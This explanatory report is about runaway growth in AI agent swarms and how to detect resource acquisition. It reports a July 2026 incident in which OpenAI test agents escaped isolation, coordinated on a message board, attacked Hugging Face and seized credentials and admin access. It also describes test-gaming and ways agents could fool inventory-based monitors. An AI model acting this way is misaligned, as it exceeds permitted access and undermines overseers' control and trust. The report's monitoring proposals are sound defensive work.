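The later version comes from a July 2026 test, the clearest case of runaway growth in these developers' accounts. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares Cursor's old and new scaffolds on the same job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With xAI's Grok 4.5 as the model, the old system "spiraled", and Cursor paused it after about two hours. The table compares the two Grok runs. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a merge conflict occurs when two agents' changes don't fit together.

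| Measure | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before the pause | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

Conflicts occurred at an increasing rate even though the job stayed the same. Each conflict gave agents more to fix, and their fixes could conflict with other changes. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file, and three separate packages handled SQL, the database's query language, because planners had duplicated each other's work.

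The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits, with at most about half a conflict per commit. This rate may therefore have fallen by only about half, while the number of commits fell by a factor of 70. A monitor that tracked only conflicts per commit would have missed most of the difference between the two runs.

Neither the model nor the scaffold alone can explain the spiral, because both runs used the same model and the old scaffold didn't spiral in this way with every model. The comparison also doesn't show which change to the scaffold mattered, since Cursor had changed several things at once, including the system for storing code, the way planners recorded decisions and the treatment of oversized files. Cursor had also wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced "runaway spirals" unlike anything the other models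 did. Lin suspects that the model takes literal and emphasized wording too seriously. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts and used GPT-5.5 instead.

A system can also build too much without spiraling. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the old and new scaffolds both eventually passed the whole test suite. The old one produced 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one 9,908. Since both passed, most of the extra 54,000 lines were probably unnecessary.

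The test also shows that the administrative ratio, meaning the ratio of coordination to work, depends heavily on whether it is measured in tokens or dollars. When Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did the planning and Composer 2.5 did the work, the planners used only a small share of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the run's $1,339 cost. The workers cost $411, so the ratio in dollars was about 2.3.

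The new scaffold includes a shared folder of notes called the Field Guide. The agents maintain it themselves, and every new agent reads it at the start. The folder has a fixed line limit, so once it is full, an agent has to shorten or remove something before adding more. This is a simple way to keep the notes from growing indefinitely, though Lin calls the folder an early experiment.

### A loop with no tree

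An agent can also run up costs without delegating. A report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant describes an accounting agent that made over 15,000 calls in under an hour. Because the agent was looping rather than creating more and more subagents, limits on depth or on the number of subagents would not have stopped it, but a limit on calls or running time would have.

Budget alerts may come too late for such a loop. An InfoQ (2026) article on controlling the cost of agents notes that Amazon's cloud logs show a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data about a day later. An agent making 15,000 calls an hour would make 360,000 in that time. A tree that doubled every hour would in principle grow nearly 17 million times larger over the same period, so it would reach some other limit first. Alerts on the calls themselves can catch both kinds of growth much earlier.

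### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests formed an organization that nobody had planned. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

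The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a program. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be exploited through the intended flaw. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs with different budgets, and many lasted for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

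Late on July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service that the runs shared. Other agents found the message and replied, and they began using the service as a message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers that the test expected. They didn't rely on them because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't found in the intended way. Most of the agents' later work was an attempt to get around this check, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

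### Coordinators, recruiters and a successor

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as the founder discovered the board. It had a much larger budget left than the founder, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent reasoned that it should build a way to delegate instead of handling everything itself, and then sent hundreds of assignments.

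The founder's successor was influential, but it didn't run the whole organization. It sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 but only about 5% by July 11, as it became less active and other coordinators took on more. Wijk and colleagues warn that these shares are uncertain. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they took from the successor. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%.

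Some long-running agents looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give other agents information. They might argue that an agent had already spoiled its chances and that the result would help hundreds of others. Several of the agents they persuaded crashed or ended their own runs.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. A file or project could have an owner, and an agent could ask others to hold or veto an action. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, another agent checked how a team had handled this before, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In a less careful case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

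Agents added more structure as the board became crowded. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long, and this time others copied it. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Agents also shared scripts for sending files and built an automated system to record when their working environments restarted.

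This resembles the growth of coordination in human organizations, but it is harder to measure. Wijk and colleagues sorted messages by type, and excluding files, only about 5% of them count as coordination. The true share is probably higher, because they sorted messages by their opening letters and one of the successor's assignments opens like an ordinary reply. Many agents also did technical work while directing others, so they are hard to divide into coordinators and workers.

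### Recruitment and new batches

The organization grew by recruiting runs that OpenAI had already launched. Wijk and colleagues don't describe any member starting a new agent, so the agents' reproduction number, in the usual sense, was apparently zero. Assignments did lead to further assignments, but nobody has measured how many each one led to.

The early figures don't look like steady exponential growth either. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours, 76 had. If the number had kept multiplying at the rate of the first three hours, it would have passed 2,800 by then. Messages also slowed, from 1,188 in the first three hours to 765 in the next three.

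Much of the later growth came from new sets of runs that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. In a branching process, such arrivals count as immigration rather than births. Many newcomers probably found the board because they had the same kind of impossible task and searched the same service for a way around it. An earlier board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. Agents can therefore gather in one place because they share a reason to go there, without recruiting one another.

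Participation in the attack grew faster than membership. On July 11, after one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's systems, the share of active members taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. Because these were existing members changing what they worked on, a count of agents would not have shown most of the increase.

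At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because they saw no agents discussing a time when many would run out of budget together. Activity on the board then fell sharply. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer, which may have reduced interest in continuing it. On July 13, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

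We therefore can't tell whether the organization would have shrunk by itself. Some of its structure outlasted its members. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signed messages. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents using a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

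### Gathering resources or chasing a score

The agents gathered things useful for many goals, including internet access, passwords, computing on other people's machines and administrator rights. But they also shared an immediate goal, which was to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants and list every reason those agents gave.

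| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, which supports interpreting their behavior as acquisition. But at least 63 of those 66 were also interested in the scorer, since only three of the 100 were not. The AI agent that labeled these interests also picked one main reason for each agent. About 60% were mainly after information about the scorer, about 30% were after solutions or records of attempts, and around 10% were after anything else on the list. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

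Agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help. Some were just looking for something useful to the others, and one reasoned that general capabilities might benefit its peers. This resembles gathering resources for any future use. On July 13, agents also gained administrator credentials for the internal service. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure whether the agents used them before the period under investigation ended.

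The volunteers are evidence against the idea that each agent was gathering resources for itself. One agent agreed to end its run for an experiment despite having a very large budget left, although the investigators couldn't establish what happened next. An agent that wanted to keep as much as possible would have little reason to agree. The agents may still have been gathering resources for the group, in which case it would make sense to give up one member's budget for information that helped hundreds of others.

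The successor's behavior looks more like the pursuit of a score. It pursued a possible connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs under test, and it seemed to drop the attack when other agents found no connection. Its transcript ends soon afterward, so it may also have run out of budget.

The agents needed none of the access they gained, because they already had answers that would have passed. But they believed they still had to defeat a hidden check, and almost any password or server might have helped with that. When a task is impossible and the obstacle is imagined, an agent has no natural point at which it has enough access.

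Training is another possible cause. OpenAI reports that the internal model was in training while agents were using message boards, which they began doing in May, so it may have learned that looking for other agents is useful. When OpenAI replaced the internal service on July 6, it erased the messages on an older board, and agents built a new one within two days. This resembles the test suggested earlier, of deleting leftovers to see whether agents rebuild them, except that these agents had new tasks, many of them impossible, which gave them a reason to ask for help again.

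OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. The company has an interest in that description, but most of the independent evidence supports it. The agents gathered resources as a means of solving the tests, often far beyond what they were allowed to use, and the incident doesn't show that they valued those resources apart from the score. The best evidence on that question would be what an agent does with its access after it has passed, but in this test the run ends when the agent submits an answer.

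### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the main board, but that a little under 10% of the activity is missing, partly because environments restarted. They had to reconstruct when individual actions happened. In a test on actions with known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but some estimates could be off by hours.

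Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of subagents themselves. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand or left out the most important findings, and the investigators could check only part of it. The same model had taken part in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied, and they found that it sometimes sided with the agents it was reading about.

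OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, and it withheld some figures on budgets and the number of runs it had launched. The agreement also left out how training produced the behavior and whether it was part of a wider pattern, both of which matter for the causes of growth. OpenAI's own report covers more of the history, but Wijk and colleagues did not check its claims.

### Counts without a denominator

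If "tens of thousands" of runs means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of the total. If 30% of the runs had impossible tasks, there were at least 6,000 such runs, and 1,200 is at most a fifth of that number. Both shares could be much lower, because there may have been many more runs. Neither shows whether the other agents found the board and ignored it or never came across it.

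The split between models has the same problem. Although 95% of the attackers ran on the internal model, it may not have been more inclined to attack, because OpenAI may have launched far more runs with it. The transcripts found by searching for traces of the board, which include 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, allow a rough comparison. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, that is 35 agents, or about 29% of the Sol agents with such traces, compared with about 62% for the internal model. So the internal model's agents seem to have been more likely to join once they had found the board. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since agents that stopped before July 11 had less chance to take part.

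Cursor reported spirals with GPT-5.6 Sol but did not give the number of attempts, so the rate is unknown. Three spirals in four attempts would make the model nearly unusable in that system, while three in a thousand would be a nuisance. The accounting agent is a single case, which shows that such loops happen but not how often.

The measured rate of runaway growth also depends on which agents are counted. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In so few steps, an agent has little opportunity to build up a queue or an organization. The rate across all agents could therefore be tiny even if runaway growth were common among those that work for days, and there may now be more of these than the 2025 figure suggests.

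## Measurable baselines for telling ordinary growth from acquisition

Deciding whether twenty subagents is too many requires some idea of how many to expect, and there seems to be no accepted standard for that. The closest official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), in which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA list ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends limiting agents' access to what their tasks require, but leaves each company to set its own indicators of an incident. Pogorelec's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that many security teams are still struggling to establish what normal agent activity looks like.

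Even the log format is unsettled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from an open-source project for monitoring software, covers how to record agent creation and calls to agents. In April 2026, a companion page, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, did not yet list the conventions as stable.

Researchers have measured excess in individual experiments, though. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) uses the formula

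excess = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

where the minimum is the cheapest way to do the task with a given reliability. An agent that spends five times the minimum has an excess of 4. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) has a "Greed Index" for four simulated agents, which divides the power they took by the power they all needed to survive.

The eight measures below apply the same idea to delegation. They are proposals based on the models, experiments and records described above, and nobody has validated them as a set.

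### How the tree grows

The reproduction number at level *d* is

R(*d*) = subagents at level *d* + 1 / agents at level *d*

with the first agent at level 0. The log has to record each agent's parent. An average over a whole finished tree is useless, because every agent except the first has exactly one parent. A tree of 21 agents always averages 20/21, or 0.95, whatever its shape. Values that stay above 1 from level to level are the sign of growth that feeds itself.

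The best comparison comes from *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), which analyzed logs of real Claude Code and Codex use. Only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions started any subagents, and no subagent started another, so R(1) was zero. Many experiments can't provide a comparison because they forbid subagents from starting their own. *When to Use Subagents* (2026), for example, allowed one level of delegation to "prevent unbounded agent proliferation". R is also zero at a product's own depth limit, so the log should include refused launches.

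A large task is a good reason to make a tree of subagents wide, but a weak reason to make it deep. In a model by He that weighs lost findings against errors reaching the main agent, the best tree has one level of subagents for a hundred findings and only three for a million. The model's best trees are probably too deep, because it counts any error that reaches the main agent as a total failure, which is too harsh.

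The second measure is the number of subagents as a function of task size:

N = k × S^α

Here S is the size of the task, such as the number of files, and k and α come from past runs. The exponent α works like the one for managers, and when it is 0 the formula gives the same number for every task.

S has to be measured from the assignment, because delegation changes how large a run appears. When He compared sessions by their total number of tool calls, larger sessions delegated more, but the total included the subagents' own calls. Counting only the calls before the first delegation reversed the result, because sessions that delegated early then looked small. In a third analysis, which used only what had happened before each decision, doubling the material in an agent's context lowered the odds of delegating by about 3%.

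### What the extra agents contribute

The administrative ratio in terms of spending is

A = spending on coordination / spending on the work itself

The log needs to include the cost and purpose of each call, with briefing, waiting and merging counted as coordination. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives a rough comparison from an agent that had to assign at least five tasks to subagents. About 28% of the main agent's tool calls went to coordinating them, so the ratio of coordination to other calls was 0.28/0.72, or 0.39. The agent completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The ratio comes from one run with compulsory delegation and is based on calls instead of dollars, so a ratio of 0.39 elsewhere might mean something different.

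Marginal yield is the extra output from m more agents, divided by m:

Y = (output with n + m agents − output with n agents) / m

You can't tell from a single log what fewer agents would have achieved, so this measure needs repeated runs with different caps. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) varied budgets in a similar way. Raising Claude Fable 5's budget from $1 to $5 improved its quality score by 30.4 points (7.6 per extra dollar), going from $5 to $10 added 6.3 (1.3 per extra dollar), and going from $10 to $50 added 6.7 (0.17 per extra dollar). GPT-5.6 Sol gained 11.2 points from the first increase and almost nothing from the others. A low yield is therefore normal at the top of a generous budget.

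### What happens when work runs out

The backlog ratio needs a log of where each task came from and when it was finished:

G = tasks the agents create / tasks they finish, after outside work stops

As in the queue model, the dividing line is 1. An operator can measure G by holding back new requests for an hour.

Shrinkage compares the fall in agents with the fall in work:

F = percentage fall in agents / percentage fall in work

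A value of 1 means they fall in proportion. The fitted curve for N is a better comparison than the value of about 0.4 for school administrators.

The share kept after completion is

K = leftovers that nobody asked for / items acquired during the run

with separate values for agents, credentials and storage. It takes an inventory before the run and another some time after it, both from the machine and not from the agents' own reports. The delay is important. In the runs that Li and colleagues studied, Claude Code's last subagent typically finished at the very end of the run, while Codex's finished with about 17% of the run left. An immediate inventory could mistake Claude Code's final reviewers for a reserve. Files that the scaffold saves by default, such as transcripts, shouldn't count either. No published comparison value seems to exist, but on a machine that is deleted after each job, K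 should be zero for anything stored on it.

### What the agents can reach

The breadth of permissions is

B = (permissions held − permissions needed) / permissions needed

The log has to link each permission to an agent and show how the agent got it, because broad access that a developer granted at the start is weak evidence about the agent. Tools for tracking this are still being developed. NIST had produced a draft concept paper on agent identity by February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and followed it in October with a set of principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

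*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models on system administration tasks. It defined the minimum resources and permissions for each task and used another model as a judge to flag anything beyond them. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only user might also give itself administrator access without a password. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and people who checked the flags agreed with 40. Corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% depending on the model. These rates probably understate unneeded access, because the judge was told to ignore extra administrator commands that were standard practice. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are also no longer the strongest.

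The right to read one folder and the right to create new accounts each add one to a count of permissions, so an operator should also list the most powerful permissions separately.

### Fitting the expected range

To set a baseline, an operator could run the same kind of task at several sizes, with the model, instructions, tools and budget held constant. Suppose 30 reviews each of 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 files use an average of 3, 6, 12 and 24 subagents. Four times as many files lead to twice as many subagents, so α is 0.5 and the fitted curve is

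N = 0.6 × √S

If 95% of the runs are within a factor of two of this curve, the expected range for 100 files is 3 to 12 subagents. A run with 20 has 14 more than expected and is outside the range. When many runs have no subagents, as in real use, the operator would first estimate the chance that an agent delegates, then fit the curve only to runs with delegation.

Baseline tasks should match in difficulty as well as size, because an agent that is stuck tries more things, including some it isn't permitted to do. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The pattern held when Azarm and colleagues compared runs of the same task.

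The fitted range shows what an agent usually does, which may be more than the task needs. If the agent always keeps a reserve, the baseline includes it. The fixed-number runs in the proposed file-review experiment would provide a second baseline, the smallest number of subagents that can complete the task.

Writing down an ideal plan takes less work but is less reliable. In *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), annotators decided which of 166 workplace tasks called for subagents, and how many. An agent given these plans succeeded about as often as one working alone, but its solved tasks cost about 3.2 times as much. The annotators had looked for as much parallel work as possible, so their plans are closer to a generous allowance than a minimum.

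Ding and colleagues also show how much a baseline can vary. The annotators judged that one agent was enough for 77 of the tasks. The table gives the share of those tasks on which the agent used subagents anyway.

| Model | Setup | Delegated without need |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | general subagents | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | specialized subagents | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | general subagents, required planning step | 61.0% |
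| MiniMax-M3 | specialized subagents | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | specialized subagents | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | specialized subagents | 93.5% |

Replacing the general subagents with specialized ones made DeepSeek's model delegate unnecessarily six times as often on the same tasks. An operator still using the old baseline might mistake this increase for a change in the model's goals.

Other studies also found differences between models. When the prompts left the choice open, GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of 100 file reviews and Grok 4.6 in five, according to Smyth and colleagues. On accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, at 4.9 subagents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest, at between 0.2 and 0.4. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, because the models that delegated most didn't gain most from the scaffold. Qwen3.5-397B was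 among the heaviest users of parallel subagents in SwarmBench, where delegation was compulsory, so a model's baseline in one scaffold may not hold in another. After any change of model or prompt, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same reference tasks and fit the curve again.

### A constructed log

The following invented log applies the baseline above. At 09:00 an agent gets a job to review 100 files. It starts eight subagents, and four of those start three each, for a total of 20. The last 12 start none, although the depth limit allows more. At 11:00 a second job arrives with only 25 files. The agent starts no new subagents but keeps 18 of the 20 open.

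The last outside request arrives at noon, when ten tasks are waiting. The agents finish those and two more that they add themselves, and the queue is empty by 13:00. An inventory at 14:00 lists 15 subagents as open and idle.

The jobs needed two permissions, but the developer had granted four. During the run, the agents also obtained five passwords that each gave them one more permission, and three of those passwords are still in their notes. About the temporary files, 1 GB of the original 8 GB remains. Coordination cost $4, and reviewing cost $10. In separate runs on the same 100 files, agents found 33 defects with no subagents, 45 with six and 46 with 20.

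| Measure | Calculation | Result | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | 8 / 1 | 8 | 3 to 12 |
| R(1) | 12 / 8 | 1.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| R(2) | 0 / 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Subagents for 100 files | 8 + 12 | 20 | 3 to 12 |
| Administrative ratio | $4 / $10 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Marginal yield after the sixth | (46 − 45) / 14 | 0.07 defects | well below the 2 per agent for the first six |
| Backlog ratio | 2 / 12 | 0.17 | below 1 |
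| Shrinkage | 10% / 75% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Subagents kept | 15 / 20 | 75% | near 0% |
| Credentials kept | 3 / 5 | 60% | 0% |
| Storage kept | 1 GB / 8 GB | 13% | up to 20% |
| Breadth of permissions | (9 − 2) / 2 | 3.5 | 1 |

The curve predicts that when the work falls by 75%, the number of subagents will fall from six to three, or by 50%, so the expected shrinkage is 50/75, or 0.67. The expected breadth is 1 because the developer had already granted twice as many permissions as the jobs needed.

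The system isn't creating work for itself, since its queue emptied and the second level of subagents started no others. But it has more subagents and access than it needs. The last 14 subagents found almost nothing, most of them stayed open, and the system obtained passwords that neither job required. An instruction to stay ready for more reviews could explain the idle subagents, but it would explain the passwords less easily.

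### Three systems with twenty subagents

The next table compares this log with two other invented systems that also started 20 subagents. One has a large review to do. In the other, agents comment on each other's reviews and add a new task for each comment.

| | Large task | Self-feeding loop | Surplus capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected subagents | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| R(0), R(1), R(2) | 20, 0, none | 2, 3, 2 | 8, 1.5, 0 |
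| Backlog ratio | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Open two hours after the last request | 0 | 20, all busy | 15, all idle |
| Unneeded permissions obtained | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The fitted curve classifies the large task as normal but gives the other two cases the same excess of 14. The backlog ratio distinguishes the loop from the surplus, as does checking whether the open subagents are doing anything. Both could occur at once in a real system, for instance if the loop also led agents to collect passwords.

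### Why one excess is weak evidence

Suppose that 1% of runs involve instrumental resource acquisition, and that idle subagents appear in 60% of those runs, 20 times the 3% rate in other runs. Out of 10,000 runs, idle subagents would appear in 60 of the 100 with acquisition and 297 of the 9,900 without it. The probability that a run with idle subagents involves acquisition is therefore 60/357, or about 17%.

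The same calculation in odds is 1 to 99 multiplied by 20, or 20 to 99. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody knows. The same sign gives a probability of only 2% if the starting probability is 0.1%, and 69% if it is 10%.

The factor of 20 is also an assumption. Measuring it would require a set of confirmed cases, and there are hardly any. Azarm and colleagues created artificial cases by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and expand its scope, and their judge flagged all 40 runs. But an agent following those instructions is probably more blatant than one that gathers resources unprompted, so a factor based on these runs would be too high.

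Reading what the agents did may provide much stronger evidence than counting them. The *SysAdmin* judge wrongly flagged 11 of about 2,760 harmless tasks. If it also caught every real case, a flag would be about 250 times as likely when an agent exceeded its task as when it did not, and a flag would raise a prior probability of 1% to about 72%. This estimate is optimistic because people checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed.

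### Which signs to combine

The likelihood ratios for two signs can be multiplied only if, among runs of the same kind, one sign doesn't make the other more likely. Suppose kept credentials are 10 times as likely under acquisition as under ordinary growth. If they are independent of idle subagents in this sense, the odds of acquisition become 200 to 99, a probability of 67%. But a scaffold without a cleanup step would leave both behind. If kept credentials are only twice as likely under acquisition once we know that subagents were left open, the odds are 40 to 99, a probability of 29%.

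Several rows of the constructed log probably count the same thing. One instruction to delegate freely could cause the high R(1), the excess number and the low marginal yield. A missing cleanup step could explain both the low shrinkage and everything left at the end. The five passwords count toward both the share of credentials kept and the breadth of permissions. So the log contains perhaps three separate signs (too many subagents, leftovers and unneeded access), and even these may be related. Azarm and colleagues had a similar problem with five specialized judges, since a hidden way back into a system could count as both concealment and self-preservation. They added one judge that assesses all five categories.

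An operator can check harmless reference runs to see whether the two signs overlap. If agents keep credentials much more often in runs where they also leave subagents open, the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. A new test usually adds more evidence than another measurement from the same log. In this example, the operator could tell the agent that no further work is coming and see whether it closes the 15 subagents and deletes the passwords.

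Using many measures also produces more false alarms. If each of eight independent measures wrongly flags 5% of normal runs, about 34% of normal runs will have at least one flag.

### When a broad search looks like acquisition

A search can need many agents even if most of them find nothing. Suppose a leaked password is in one of 20 code repositories, and an agent sends one subagent to each. Nineteen find nothing, so their measured yield is zero. But each had a 5% chance of success, and the agent couldn't know in advance which would succeed. Marginal yield should therefore be averaged over many searches, and "permissions needed" should mean the permissions that looked necessary at the start. This search needs permission to read all 20 repositories, but not to change them. A baseline from ordinary file reviews would flag the search on both measures.

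Simple inefficiency also causes false alarms. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of agents that arrange rides, one agent completed an airport pickup but asked for the same address three times after the user told it to handle the matter. In *SysAdmin*, Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and started on them without being asked, guessing what they required. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, though it looks more like expansion than the repeated questions do.

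Ratios exaggerate such mistakes on small jobs. One unneeded subagent is an excess of 100% when the task needs one, and 5% when it needs 20. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* found the highest ratios on the simplest tasks, so an alarm should trigger only when the excess also passes a minimum number of agents or dollars.

### What the measures miss

A single agent with administrator rights can acquire a great deal without starting any subagents. Its reproduction number is zero, and its administrative ratio may look excellent. Only the breadth of its permissions and the share of credentials it keeps would reveal the acquisition, and only if the log covers every way of getting access, including those that require no request, such as finding a password in a file.

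Most of the measures also fail to detect recruitment outside the delegation tree. In the July incident at OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined a shared effort through a message board, although apparently none of them had started another. To detect this, an operator would have to log messages, shared files and changes in what each agent is working on. The log would also have to show that the message came before the change in an agent's work. The operator could then calculate a separate recruitment number, which is how many existing agents each member draws into its project.

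Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The measures in this section improve detection only inside systems the operator already logs. If an agent rents a server with an account the operator doesn't know about, none of the formulas will include that server or the agents on it.

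### Systems trained to keep the numbers low

If developers train a model to score well on these measures, low values will become weaker evidence of restraint. Models already game other tests. In *SysAdmin*, GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the test and wrote a fake program that returned the expected answers.

The system in the constructed log could reduce the share of subagents it keeps from 75% to zero by closing all 15 before the inventory and scheduling a job to restart them an hour later. It could also give the work of 20 subagents to six, which would bring the count into the normal range even if the system still spent $14 on a job that should cost $6. The system could learn either habit through ordinary training, without intending to deceive, because training would reward whatever lowered the score.

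Some checks are harder to get around. The model provider's bill includes every call made on the account, whether by the main agent, a subagent or a scheduled job. Inventories at random times would catch some of the subagents that close just before an expected inspection. Developers can also keep a few measures out of training and see whether they improve along with the rest. If the number of subagents falls by two thirds while the bill and the list of permissions stay the same, the training has probably changed little besides the count.
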